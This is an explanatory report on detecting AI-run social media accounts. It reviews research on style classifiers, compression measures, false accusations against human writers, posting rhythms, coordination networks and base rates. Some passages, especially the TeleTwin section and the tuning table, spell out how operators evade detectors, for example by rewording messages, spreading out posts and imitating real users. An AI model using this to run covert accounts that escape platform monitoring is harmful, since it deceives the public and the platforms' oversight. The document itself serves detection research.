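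Personal writing habits are so persistent that, in tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 named the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users, given only the text of a comment. If a real person's normal style resembles a model's, a detector makes the same mistake on each new post, so more posts make it more confident without making it more accurate.

### One-sentence replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit

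The most detailed comparison of human and machine style on social media is *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, November 2025). Nine open-weight models, eight small and one large, wrote one-sentence replies to real messages, imitating a particular user in each reply. The study covered 250 users of X, 492 users of Reddit's r/politics and 59 Bluesky personas built from groups of similar accounts, with 20 replies for each. The prompt included a description of the user that GPT-4o had written from the user's earlier replies.

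The researchers then trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and AI replies and tested it on replies left out of the training. It was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform, compared with 50% for guessing.

That is far better than most detectors do on a single short post, but the researchers had trained this detector on output from the same model whose text it had to detect. An investigator rarely knows which model an operator uses, and detectors do much worse on unfamiliar material. For example, one of Trokhymovych and colleagues' classifiers fell from 0.969 on their own data to 0.714 on fox8.

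To find out what separated the replies, Pagan and colleagues trained a second classifier on features that people can interpret. A score for toxic language was among the most useful for nearly all the models. Other features varied by platform:

- On X, the numbers of hashtags and emojis separated human from AI replies well.
- On Bluesky, the length of the reply and of its words mattered more.
- On Reddit, a rough measure of how varied the vocabulary was came out strongly, along with length.

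The models also differed from people in how often they used words for positive emotion, affection and optimism. None of these features measures whether a reply is correct or well informed, and a one-sentence reply leaves little room to show either.

The researchers then tried to make the replies harder to detect, adding one change at a time.

| Change | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
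| Add a description of the user | Little or none, sometimes a slight rise |
| Add ten of the user's real replies | Down about 2 to 6% |
| Add the user's earlier posts on related matters | Down a further 2 to 10% |
| Train the model on real replies | Mixed: often down for chat models, often up for base models |
| Write 20 replies and keep the most human-looking | Usually down a further 5 to 10 points |

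After all this, the classifier was still right 70 to 80% of the time. If it made both kinds of error equally often, a verdict of "AI" on one reply would have a likelihood ratio between 2.3 and 4. That is weak evidence, but it could become strong over an account's history.

Describing a persona did little to make a model's style convincing here, just as it did little to make models feign ignorance in the studies of simulated pupils and readers. An operator can disguise a model better by pasting in a real roofer's posts than by telling it to write like a roofer. Base models were also harder to detect than models trained to follow instructions, which fits Kang and colleagues' argument that this training lets the assistant's personality show through.

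After tuning, hashtags and emojis mattered much less for identifying AI-written replies, and average word length became the strongest clue on all three platforms. Toxicity remained useful and became more important on X and Reddit. Pagan and colleagues conclude that models imitate the form of online conversation more easily than its emotion.

They also found that the replies hardest to detect were less similar in meaning to what the real user had said. This is a serious problem for researchers who want to simulate people, but less so for a propagandist, who already knows what the account should say.

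It is less clear whether stronger models are harder to detect. In this study, the large model was no harder to detect than the small ones, while Trokhymovych and colleagues found the larger of their two models slightly harder. Those two models came from different companies, so size may not be the reason. None of the models in either study was among the strongest available in late 2026.

### Measuring style by compressing it

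A much simpler method needs no training and no language model. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, used gzip, a common program for shrinking files. It replaces a repeated string of characters with a short pointer to where the string appeared before, so repetitive text shrinks more. Their basic measure was

R = compressed size / original size

A text of 1,000 bytes that shrinks to 450 has a ratio of 0.45, and a lower ratio means more regular text.

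Hadad and colleagues compared people's and models' continuations of the same passages. The models' text compressed better, which means it was more regular, and the gap widened with length. After about 20 sentences, the human text levelled off while the machine text kept becoming more regular. They also compared 9,279 Wikipedia articles with versions from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia in which an AI model rewrites and expands the articles. The Grokipedia versions were more regular, and the gap was largest at around 50 sentences. It shrank in longer articles, partly because the model rewrites mainly the opening sections.

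The method failed on social media. Hadad and colleagues compared 20,000 posts from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, with 20,000 Reddit posts from before 2018. The difference was small and in the wrong direction, with the agents' posts slightly less regular than people's. The difference narrowed after about 25 sentences. Short texts contain little repetition for gzip to compress, and the researchers suggest that prompts for casual conversation also loosen the models' style. They had already left out the shortest posts, so one-line replies would probably provide even less evidence.

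Compression did better when combined with other measures, such as word variety and the distance between repetitions. A classifier that used all of them was right 93% of the time on the continuations, 85% on the encyclopedias and 88% on the social posts. The last figure is surprisingly high for individual posts, but Moltbook's agents weren't trying to pass as human, and the Reddit posts were at least eight years older and not matched by subject. The classifier may have learned some of those differences instead of the difference between people and machines.

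### Errors against real people

WHYY interviewed Jenny Campbell, a deaf Reddit user who writes long comments on subjects such as Jungian psychology. Other users had accused her of using AI about a dozen times in five months. "Every time I type out something intelligent, I'm accused of being AI," she wrote in one post. Her accusers seldom gave reasons. If she is right about why they suspected her, some readers already treat sounding knowledgeable as a sign of AI, and they wrongly accused her because of it.

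Autistic writers report similar accusations, often because others find their writing formal or formulaic. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested whether software makes the same mistake. They collected about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from 13 forums for autistic people and the rest from 12 general forums with similar personal stories. They took one post per author and ran these through a detector that OpenAI had released in 2019 to recognise text from its GPT-2 model.

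The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts by likely autistic writers and 1.5% of the others. The autistic group's posts were shorter, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test with every post cut to 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%. After they adjusted for features such as word length and perplexity, the odds of a flag were about 50% higher for the autistic group.

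Chambers and Kelley could not explain the gap. The autistic writers' posts had about the same perplexity as the others' and varied about as much in sentence length. The grouping was also uncertain, since anyone can post in any of the forums, and some posts from after 2020 may really have been written by AI. Chambers and Kelley think mistakes in the grouping probably hid part of the true difference. They conclude that researchers should look for bias in other detectors, and that people should limit or stop using such tools because of the harm they can do.

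The gap was four or five posts in a thousand in absolute terms. Even the lower rate would lead to many false accusations if an investigator treated one flagged post as proof. With a false alarm rate of 1.5% and independent errors, about 95% of people with 200 long posts would have at least one flagged. An account's history helps only if the investigator averages the results across all its posts.

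Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison with a current detector. *BAID* (2025), a set of tests for bias in detectors, covers demographics, age, school grade, dialect, formality, political leaning and topic, but does not list autism. The best current tools make so few errors on long English texts that they could not be wrongly flagging many people from any group well represented in the tests. However, those tests were not designed to include autistic writers, and a small group can have a higher error rate even when the average is low.

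The rate of false alarms depends heavily on the detector and on which of its verdicts are counted as AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two detectors on 20,100 web pages from before generative AI. Pangram 4 flagged two pages, and a free open model flagged 1,593, or 7.9%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI", but false alarms rose sharply when the label "mixed" was also counted. For GPTZero, they rose about tenfold once low-confidence verdicts were counted too.

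### Why style goes out of date

Reinhart told WHYY that some of the habits he identified in earlier versions of ChatGPT have become less common or disappeared in newer ones. A reader who learned in 2024 to distrust the word "camaraderie" may now be suspecting mostly posts written by people. Operators can also remove well-known signs. Trokhymovych and colleagues automatically replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks in their imitations of real users' posts, unless the real user had used them.

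Trained detectors can lose accuracy suddenly when a new model version is released. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested detection on scientific abstracts rewritten with 23 model versions from three companies. Detection dropped at a few version changes rather than declining steadily, so a detector could work through several releases and then miss much of the next one's text. Updating the detector may also make it worse at recognising text from older models, which some operators will still be using.

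Human writing changes too. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that one detection method wrongly attributed to AI 2.3% of the sentences in human-written abstracts from 2010 and 15.1% of those in abstracts from 2020, because human style had drifted. Fear of being accused of using AI speeds up the change. Campbell has stopped using em dashes and now puts mistakes into her comments on purpose, which she calls "painful". If many careful writers do the same, mistakes and plain punctuation will be weaker evidence of who wrote a post. More people on social media also now use a model to polish their posts.

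On long texts, detectors have improved along with the models. Desai and colleagues asked 72 models released over about two years who had written a document's prose and who had supplied its ideas. GPT-4o got both right 27% of the time in 2024, compared with about 91% for the strongest models in late 2026. Imitation is harder to catch, as the research group Epoch AI found when it tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. All three did well on AI text from plain prompts but missed 10 to 18% of passages in which a model had copied a particular author's style.

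Style can also mislead an investigator about which model wrote a post. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so an investigator could use it to decide which company to ask for logs. But Opus 5.5 and two other strong models attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Desai and colleagues think Moonshot may have trained Kimi on Claude's output. If an operator ran Kimi on private computers, investigators could therefore go to Anthropic, whose logs would have no record of the posts.

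## Timing, coordination and other behaviour

An operator can switch models when a style detector starts to work, but the accounts still have to publish the posts. Publishing leaves a record of when each account was active, what it linked to, whom it shared and which other accounts did the same. That record looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote the text. It can show that an account belongs to a campaign, which breadth of knowledge hardly does, but it is less useful for telling whether a person or a model runs the account.

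### The rhythm of one account

*Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) compared about 12,000 ordinary Reddit accounts with 99 that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency. Researchers call the agency's state-paid human operators "trolls". The trolls posted again within a minute 25.2% of the time, against 12.8% for ordinary users, and went quiet for more than three days 4.4% of the time, against 1.3%. A single gap between posts is therefore weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 2 for the quick posts and 3.4 for the long silences.

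The trolls were also busiest between 12:00 and 14:00 UTC, while ordinary users peaked in the American afternoon. Schneider and colleagues think the trolls wanted to shape each day's discussion in the United States early. Those hours are mid-afternoon in St Petersburg, where the agency had its offices, so the trolls' working hours may explain part of the pattern.

Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, measured how much an account's habits change over time. They wrote each Twitter account's history as a string of symbols, such as T for a post, p for a reply, r for a share and a dot for a pause. A second string recorded the kind of content, such as text, links or pictures. They cut the strings wherever the account had been inactive for an hour and compared each session with the next. One of their measures uses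 file compression, as Hadad and colleagues' measure of style did:

NCD(a, b) = [C(ab) − min{C(a), C(b)}] / max{C(a), C(b)}

C(a) is the compressed length of session a, and C(ab) is the compressed length of sessions a and b joined together. Two identical sessions compress to little more than the length of one, so they score near 0, while sessions with nothing in common score near 1.

Human accounts mostly changed by a moderate amount. Automated accounts often repeated themselves almost exactly or changed drastically, perhaps because someone had repurposed them. Ariyarathne and colleagues trained a classifier on these changes and scored it with F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign and R is the share of the campaign's accounts that are flagged. Across 32 influence campaigns on Twitter, the average F1 was 0.88, compared with 0.76 for detection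 based on synchronised posting, 0.56 for shared hashtags and 0.53 for shared retweets. The classifier judged each account by its similarity to labelled accounts, including others from the same campaign, so it suits an investigator who already has part of a network and wants to find the rest.

The ranking was different for the fox8 botnet, whose accounts used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency. Shared retweets and synchronised posting both scored 0.99, and behaviour change scored 0.94. These bots had looked ordinary individually but were easy to identify when compared with one another.

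### From shared links to a suspicious cluster

Methods that compare accounts assume that people who act independently seldom behave alike. Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, describe how to turn this assumption into a network. With shared links, it works as follows:

- Connect each account to every link it has posted.
- Give rare links more weight than popular ones.
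- Score how similar each pair of accounts is, using the weighted links.
- Connect similar accounts directly, then remove the weak connections or the poorly connected accounts.

Suppose that six accounts all post the same popular news story. A, B and C also post the same two pages from an obscure website. D and E both post a recipe, and D, E and F each post one page that nobody else does. In the simplest weighting, a link that n of the N accounts have posted gets a weight of ln(N/n). The news story gets ln(6/6), which is 0, so it has no effect. The obscure pages get 0.69 each, the recipe 1.10, and the pages that only one account posted 1.79. The similarity of accounts A and B is then

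sim(A, B) = Σ aₖbₖ / ( √Σ aₖ² × √Σ bₖ² )

where aₖ and bₖ are the weights of link k in each account's list, or 0 if the account did not post it. Any two of A, B and C have a similarity of 1. D and E have 0.27, and all other pairs have 0. If the investigator removes connections below 0.5, only a triangle of A, B and C remains.

Signs of coordination are less clear in real campaigns. Luceri and colleagues analysed 49 million tweets from campaigns in six countries and from ordinary users who discussed the same subjects. They built separate networks from shared links, shared retweets, sequences of hashtags, rapid retweets and similar text. With the cut-offs used in earlier studies, the average AUC ranged from 0.47 for similar text to 0.61 for shared links. Choosing the best cut-offs raised the range only to 0.52 to 0.72.

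Removing poorly connected accounts worked better than removing weak connections. In the retweet network for Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, the campaign accounts were mostly in the centre and the ordinary users around the edge. Merging all five networks and keeping the most central accounts gave an AUC of 0.84. Accounts in a campaign do different jobs, so looking for any one kind of behaviour catches only some of them.

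Copying text is the crudest form of coordination, and it is still common. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.07 million accounts that posted mainly in Chinese but appeared among the posts X had classified as Japanese. They counted a text as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one had done so more than three times. In 734,173 of the accounts, such texts made up at least half of the posts. X had suspended 96.8% of these accounts, compared with 22.0% of a sample of the others.

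Even crude operators disguised their copying slightly. One wording appeared in 65.6 million posts, but only 2,327 of them matched exactly before the researchers removed things like emoji, links and spaces. Most of the coordinated content was not political, so copying shows that accounts act together but not that they are trying to shift opinion. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that ordinary users can also behave alike because they join the same trends and share the same memes.

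### TeleTwin and campaigns that never repeat themselves

A language model can reword every message at almost no cost. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how this affects detectors. They needed campaigns whose members were known, which real platforms rarely provide, so they made their own. They collected 1.07 million messages, dated March to August 2025, from 195 public Telegram channels covering the Israel-Gaza and Israel-Iran conflicts. Telegram is a messaging service where a channel broadcasts to its subscribers and can forward posts from other channels.

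They then built a simulation with 100 channels, each modelled on a real one. The open model Qwen2.5-72B played every channel, using the real channel's title, description, language and eight of its posts as examples. Another 20 channels, run by officials and state media, simply replayed their real messages, which brought news into the simulation. The simulation advanced an hour at a time, and the expected number of messages from channel i in hour t was

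λᵢ(t) = rᵢ aᵢ pᵢ(h)

where rᵢ is the number of messages the real channel posted on an active day, aᵢ is the share of days on which it was active, and pᵢ(h) is the share of its messages that it posted at that hour of the day. The software used this rate to decide how often to call the model. Each time, the model read up to 12 recent messages from the state channels and the channels it usually forwarded, then wrote posts or forwarded some of what it had read.

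Antonakaki and Ioannidis set up the simulation with data from March to May and tested it on June to August. Israel and Iran went to war on 13 June. No prompt mentioned the war, but the simulated channels' daily output about the conflicts followed the real channels' output with a correlation of 0.86. A simple statistical model that posted more whenever the state channels did reached 0.64. However, the simulated channels' output about the conflicts rose only 2.2-fold on the first day of the war, compared with 10.6-fold in reality. The simulated channels also wrote about the conflicts roughly twice as often as the real ones, and a classifier separated their posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96.

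The main detection results come from fake campaigns that the researchers added to the real messages, not from the simulation. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels that imitated the voices of real ones. Every day, each channel published ten ordinary posts about the news as cover and, in most campaigns, four posts promoting an invented claim, for example that a fictitious relief group was diverting aid convoys. The researchers designed 20 campaigns and generated each three times. Five detectors then ranked the fake channels against up to 195 real ones. To stop busy news channels from looking suspicious, the researchers divided the number of matching messages between two channels by √(nᵢnⱼ), where nᵢ and nⱼ are the two channels' numbers of original posts.

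The table gives the AUC for eight of the campaigns, which had ten channels unless stated otherwise.

| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Synchrony | Similar words | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, posted within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copied, spread over six hours | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, posted within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
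| Reworded, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| The same, with a shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| The same, no link, only five channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread out, vague claims, one a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| In each channel's own voice, spread out, vague claims, one a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

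The detector for identical text scored perfectly on copied messages but around chance on reworded ones. Across all 20 campaigns, the synchrony detector scored 0.95–0.97 when the channels posted within five minutes of each other and 0.42–0.54 when they spread their posts over six hours. The detector for shared links worked only when the posts contained a shared link. An operator can therefore defeat all three by rewording the messages, spreading them out and leaving out the links.

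The detector for similar meaning converted each post into a list of numbers, as Di Ciocco and colleagues did with post titles, using a model that places English and Russian in the same space. It matched two posts if their numbers were close enough and they appeared within six hours of each other. It scored 1.00 on every campaign that promoted its claim four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

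The detector was much less useful against quiet campaigns. With one vague claim a day, the AUC was 0.94 or 0.87, but at most one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious was fake. To catch 80% of the fake channels when each used its own voice, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the real ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4.8. For the campaigns with four claims a day, it had to flag no more than 0.3%, a ratio above 260.

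The false alarms in the quiet campaign were also uneven across groups of channels. The detector flagged 29% of the channels that compile reports from public sources and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same sources resemble one another, so a detector sensitive enough to catch quiet campaigns would wrongly flag channels from some political communities much more often than others.

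Even the perfect scores may overstate how well the detectors work. The same model wrote all the cover posts, mostly in response to the same headlines, so the fake channels may have resembled one another in their ordinary posts as well. The simulation suggests that this resemblance matters. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis added campaigns to the simulation, where Qwen wrote nearly all of the background too, every detector failed, and the one for similar meaning scored only 0.57–0.61. A typical simulated channel was about 40 times as similar to the others as its real counterpart was. The fake channels in the simulation also published more cover posts, about 45 a day, which hid the campaign further. If more real channels start writing with language models, the background on real platforms may become more uniform too.

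Some simulated channels repeated a campaign's claims after reading them. In each of the two runs with reworded messages, 15 ordinary channels did so, and the detector for similar meaning wrongly flagged 11 of them. The detector could not distinguish the campaign's members from the channels the campaign had persuaded.

Accounts run by models may post similar messages without copying one another. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), simulated operatives that shared a goal wrote posts with an average similarity of 0.89, which rose to 0.91 when they made decisions together. Posts by ordinary simulated users were significantly less alike. An operator might have to work to vary the messages in meaning as well as wording.

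### Sequences of posts, replies and shares

Rewording an account's posts does not change whether it starts conversations, joins them or ignores them. *Exposing Influence Campaigns in the Age of LLMs* (Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of behaviour to separate 342 Russian trolls from 1,981 other Twitter accounts that had discussed the 2016 US election. The method ignored the text and recorded what each account did (post, share, interact with someone or do nothing) and what response it had received. A neural network learned to recognise stretches of troll activity, and each account's score was the share of its history that the network classed as troll-like.

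The AUC was about 0.91, and it fell to 0.80 when the researchers applied the method to campaigns from other countries. Most of the trolls kept posting or sharing regardless of the response they got, while ordinary users joined in discussions more. Text-based methods scored above 0.99 in the same comparison, but Ezzeddine and colleagues think this was probably because the Russians misused English in consistent ways. A language model would now correct those errors.

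Schneider and colleagues applied the idea to Reddit. Their 99 trolls came from a list of 944 suspicious accounts that Reddit had published, most of which had no activity left to study. The ordinary users came from 15 forums about news, politics, human rights and sexual identity. In each of 25 rounds, the researchers matched every troll with an ordinary user whose history was about as long.

They described each account by what it tended to do in a given situation. If N(s, a) is the number of times the account took action a in situation s, its habit is

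π(a | s) = N(s, a) / Σₐ′ N(s, a′)

Each account is represented by a table of 72 numbers, one for each combination of 12 situations, such as having just received a hostile reply, and six actions, such as starting a thread. The best version estimated these numbers by learning to imitate the account. Its median F1 was 94.9%, compared with 91.2% for a classifier that used the text of the posts. The lead was largest on new accounts. After only three actions, the simple table of frequencies scored 91.4% and the text classifier 74.2%, because trolls often began by starting several threads while new users tended to reply to existing ones.

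A simpler method that recorded only the order of actions and the gaps between them did about as well as the best version, scoring 89.8% after ten actions compared with 90.2%. *TrollMagnifier*, an earlier detector, started from known trolls on the same Reddit list and looked for accounts that behaved like them. It had an F1 of 97.8%, though on a different selection of accounts.

Of the 99 trolls, 50 mostly started threads, 31 mostly commented directly on other people's threads, and 18 behaved more like ordinary users. The three that consistently escaped detection started few threads and mostly replied. Paid staff may have avoided long exchanges because these take time. A model can reply to everyone quickly, so an AI-run account need not show this habit, which exposed most of these trolls.

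### Looking for anomalies without labelled examples

Investigators have no labelled accounts from a campaign they haven't discovered yet, so Liu, Halder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect campaign accounts without labels in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns*. They trained a model on the posting times of all accounts, including campaign members, to estimate how likely a post is at any moment given the account's earlier posts. Because most accounts are ordinary, the model mainly learns ordinary posting patterns, and an account with improbable timing gets a high anomaly score.

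A language model then read each account's posts and times and judged whether it belonged to a campaign. The researchers combined the two results as

score = f × exp(T/β)

where f is the timing score, T is the language model's verdict as a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how much that verdict counts. They tested this on five Twitter campaigns linked to Egypt, China, Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, with 7,466 campaign accounts and 59,574 ordinary ones. The average AUC was 0.88, ranging from 0.78 for Egypt to 0.93 for China.

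Timing contributed most of this. On the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure better suited to rare targets, random guessing scored 0.23, the language model's verdict alone 0.29, timing alone 0.65, and the verdict and timing together 0.72.

However, the two groups' timing may differ partly because of how the data were collected. The accounts came from *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024), by Seckin, Pote and colleagues, who found ordinary users by searching for a campaign's hashtags on the days it was active. They took up to 100 posts from each user on those dates, but they had the campaign accounts' complete histories, some covering years. Liu and colleagues limited campaign accounts to 100 posts a day to reduce the difference, but those accounts still averaged 410 posts, compared with 65 for the ordinary ones. Seckin and colleagues warn that such mismatches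 could affect detectors, and both Luceri and colleagues and Ariyarathne and colleagues tested with ordinary accounts collected in much the same way.

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that comparing bots with random users overstates how well detectors work, and that researchers should instead compare bots with genuine users who post as often.

### Do campaign accounts stick to one theme?

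The breadth-of-knowledge hypothesis predicts that AI-run accounts will cover a wider range of topics than people do. Work on influence operations often assumes the reverse. Liu and colleagues wrote in their language model's prompt that campaign accounts are often "more single-mindedly focused on campaign goals", while ordinary users also post about unrelated things, but they did not measure whether this was true of their accounts. The model's verdict alone was barely better than guessing, but the prompt also listed several other signs, so this result doesn't show whether the assumption is right.

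Some apparent support comes from how researchers describe campaigns. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) characterises each coordinated group by the words it used unusually often compared with the whole dataset. Any group would have such words, however many topics its members wrote about. *Disinformation Warfare* (2018) found that Russian trolls actively spread political content, but it compared them with random users, and a genuine political enthusiast would stand out from those users too.

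The Reddit trolls were active in a wide range of forums. Schneider and colleagues list those where they were most active, including r/AskReddit (5.2% of their activity), r/CryptoCurrency (4.4%), r/funny (3.6%) and r/aww, a forum for cute animals (1.6%). Five forums about policing and race made up about 11%, and the 20 most popular forums together made up about half. These figures pool all the trolls, so a network of narrow accounts with different specialities could also produce them.

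The fox8 accounts mostly posted about cryptocurrency, which fits the single-theme pattern. Ariyarathne and colleagues found that these bots varied their mix of links, pictures and text more than people did. Their study left changes of topic to future work.

Seckin and colleagues' data would allow a direct test that compares the topic breadth of campaign accounts with that of ordinary users who have the same number of posts over the same period. Without that matching, the campaign accounts would probably look too broad because their histories are longer. The ordinary users' breadth would also be unreliable, because Seckin and colleagues found them through the campaign's hashtags.

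If campaign accounts do stick to one theme, any broad knowledge is most likely to show in their cover posts, which operators add to make an account look like a person with ordinary interests. TeleTwin's fake channels published ten cover posts for every four that promoted a claim, but these cover posts reacted to the day's headlines, which requires little knowledge.

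## From suspicious signs to a verdict

An investigator may find that an account is well informed on many subjects, that a detector flags its style and that it posts at all hours. Each of these signs has a likelihood ratio, but even a large ratio does not show how probable it is that a model runs the account, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of examined accounts that are AI-run.

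Bayes' rule combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the ratio of AI-run accounts to human-run ones before anyone checks for the sign. If one account in a hundred is AI-run, the prior odds are 1 to 99. The posterior odds are the same ratio among accounts that show the sign. Odds of a to b correspond to a probability of a/(a + b).

### Nine right answers out of ten

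The KnowledgeGain figures from Soós and colleagues allow a worked example. Their students got 35.2% of science questions right, and a model answering directly got 91.6%. Suppose an investigator asks an account ten such questions and it gets at least nine right. If p is the chance of a right answer to each question, and the answers are independent, the chance of this result is

10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

A person would manage it about 0.06% of the time and the model about 80% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is near 1,400. If one account in a hundred is run by AI, the posterior odds are 1,400 to 99, or about 14 to 1, so the account has about a 93% chance of being run by AI.

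The researchers' full simulator, tuned to imitate the students' ignorance, got 39.1% right. It would reach nine out of ten about 0.14% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.4. A score that high raises the probability that an account is AI-run only from 1% to about 2.4%, and the test misses nearly all accounts of this kind.

The test looks much better than it is because it assumes that a person's ten answers are independent, like tosses of the same weighted coin. Someone who knows the first nine answers is probably well read and likely to know the tenth. Suppose one person in a hundred has a 90% chance of getting each question right, and everyone else's chance is slightly below 35.2%, so the average stays at 35.2%. The share of people with nine or more right answers then rises to about 0.8%, the ratio falls to about 100, and the probability falls from 93% to 51%. If one person in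 twenty were that well read, the probability would be 18%.

An account's ordinary posts are weaker evidence than a quiz because people choose what to post about, while the students had to answer whatever the researchers asked. Someone who comments only on familiar subjects could be right nine times out of ten and still know no more than an average student.

### People who look like models

Four kinds of human account could pass the ten-question test, and the table compares them with an ordinary person. The shared account is run by five people who each have the students' average score, know different things and leave each question to whoever knows the answer. For people who look things up, the figure is the students' average after reading a news article about the topic.

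| Who answers | Right answers | Chance of nine or more | Ratio, model against this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | 35.2% | 0.06% | 1,400 |
| Person who has read an article on each topic | 80% | 38% | 2.1 |
| Five people sharing an account | 89% | 68% | 1.2 |
| Polymath | 90% | 74% | 1.1 |
| Person pasting in a chatbot's answers | 91.6% | 80% | 1 |

The overall ratio depends on how many people look up the answers. If one in five did, the ratio would be about 10 and the probability about 9%. Shared accounts are less of a problem, because a company or newsroom usually names itself, so an investigator can leave it out of the comparison. An account that already covered many subjects before 2020 probably belongs to a polymath, unless somebody has since sold or stolen it.

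Some people use AI to write, which limits the ratio whatever questions are asked. If a share c of human accounts pastes in answers from the same kind of model, the ratio cannot exceed 1/c, because those accounts answer hard questions as well as the AI accounts do. If 2% of people do this, the ratio in the example is about 48 and the probability is 33%.

### How much text AI writes

The base rate matters as much as the ratio. The table shows, for three base rates, the probability that a model runs an account that gave nine right answers.

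| Likelihood ratio | 1 in 1,000 AI-run | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 (model imitates human ignorance) | 0.2% | 2.4% | 21% |
| 48 (2% of people paste in answers) | 4.6% | 33% | 84% |
| 1,400 (everyone answers unaided) | 58% | 93% | 99% |

Recent studies don't count covert AI-run accounts, so the nearest evidence is the share of text that AI wrote. The detection company Pangram launched a browser extension in April 2026 that scans posts as people scroll. Its first report covered 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words, according to PPC Land, all from users who had agreed to share their data. The Decoder gives the share of posts from April to June that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated:

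| Platform | 50–250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |

Replies on Reddit were 98% human-written. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told 404 Media in *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that the figures are probably a lower bound, because people who install a detector are more likely to block AI posters. The sample covers only what those volunteers saw, which may differ from what the platforms contain.

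Older estimates for Reddit are also low. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) attributed 2.45% of Reddit posts to AI in October 2024, compared with 37.03% on Medium and 38.95% on Quora. The Medium figure is higher than either of Pangram's for 2026. That is probably because the detectors or samples differ, not because AI writing on Medium fell, so an investigator should not infer a trend from figures produced by different tools.

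La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, examined about 9 million long comments posted to 51 Reddit forums between 2022 and 2024. They counted a comment as AI-written only if their detector was at least 99% confident. The monthly share peaked at 8.46% in r/teenagers, 6.33% in r/askscience and 1.28% in r/politics. Lowering the threshold to 95% doubled their estimate. Some of the flagged r/teenagers comments predated ChatGPT and were repetitive and unpunctuated. The researchers attribute these to earlier text generators, but some may have been false alarms.

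The same detector could miss a lot of AI text. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) had four models write replies to real Reddit posts. The detector separated GPT-4o's replies from human ones with an AUC of 0.794, but its AUC for the other three models was only 0.55 to 0.66. It did much better on full posts. Comparing 2021–22 with 2024–25, they estimated that the share of posts written by AI rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice forums than in hobby forums. They don't give an absolute share, because that would require their test texts to represent all the AI writing on Reddit.

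Researchers can correct a flagged share if they know how often the detector errs. In the simplest version,

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

where f is the share of human texts the detector flags and s is the share of AI texts it catches. If it flags 12% of texts, with f at 2% and s at 80%, the true share is about 13%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* uses a more elaborate form of this correction, estimating f from pages published before 2022 and s from texts of known origin. It puts the share of web pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text at about 24% in August 2026.

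Fortune (2026) reports that Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in 10% of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, compared with about 2% five years earlier. Pew counted the pages its detector flagged, without correcting for false alarms. The earlier pages predate ChatGPT, so most of the 2% were probably false alarms.

### From texts to accounts

None of these percentages can be used as the share of accounts that are AI-run. Pangram found the most AI text on LinkedIn, where people post under their own names and often have a model write for them. If an investigator used LinkedIn's 41% as a base rate, nearly any suspicious sign would seem to prove that an account was AI-run, though most of those accounts probably belong to the people they name.

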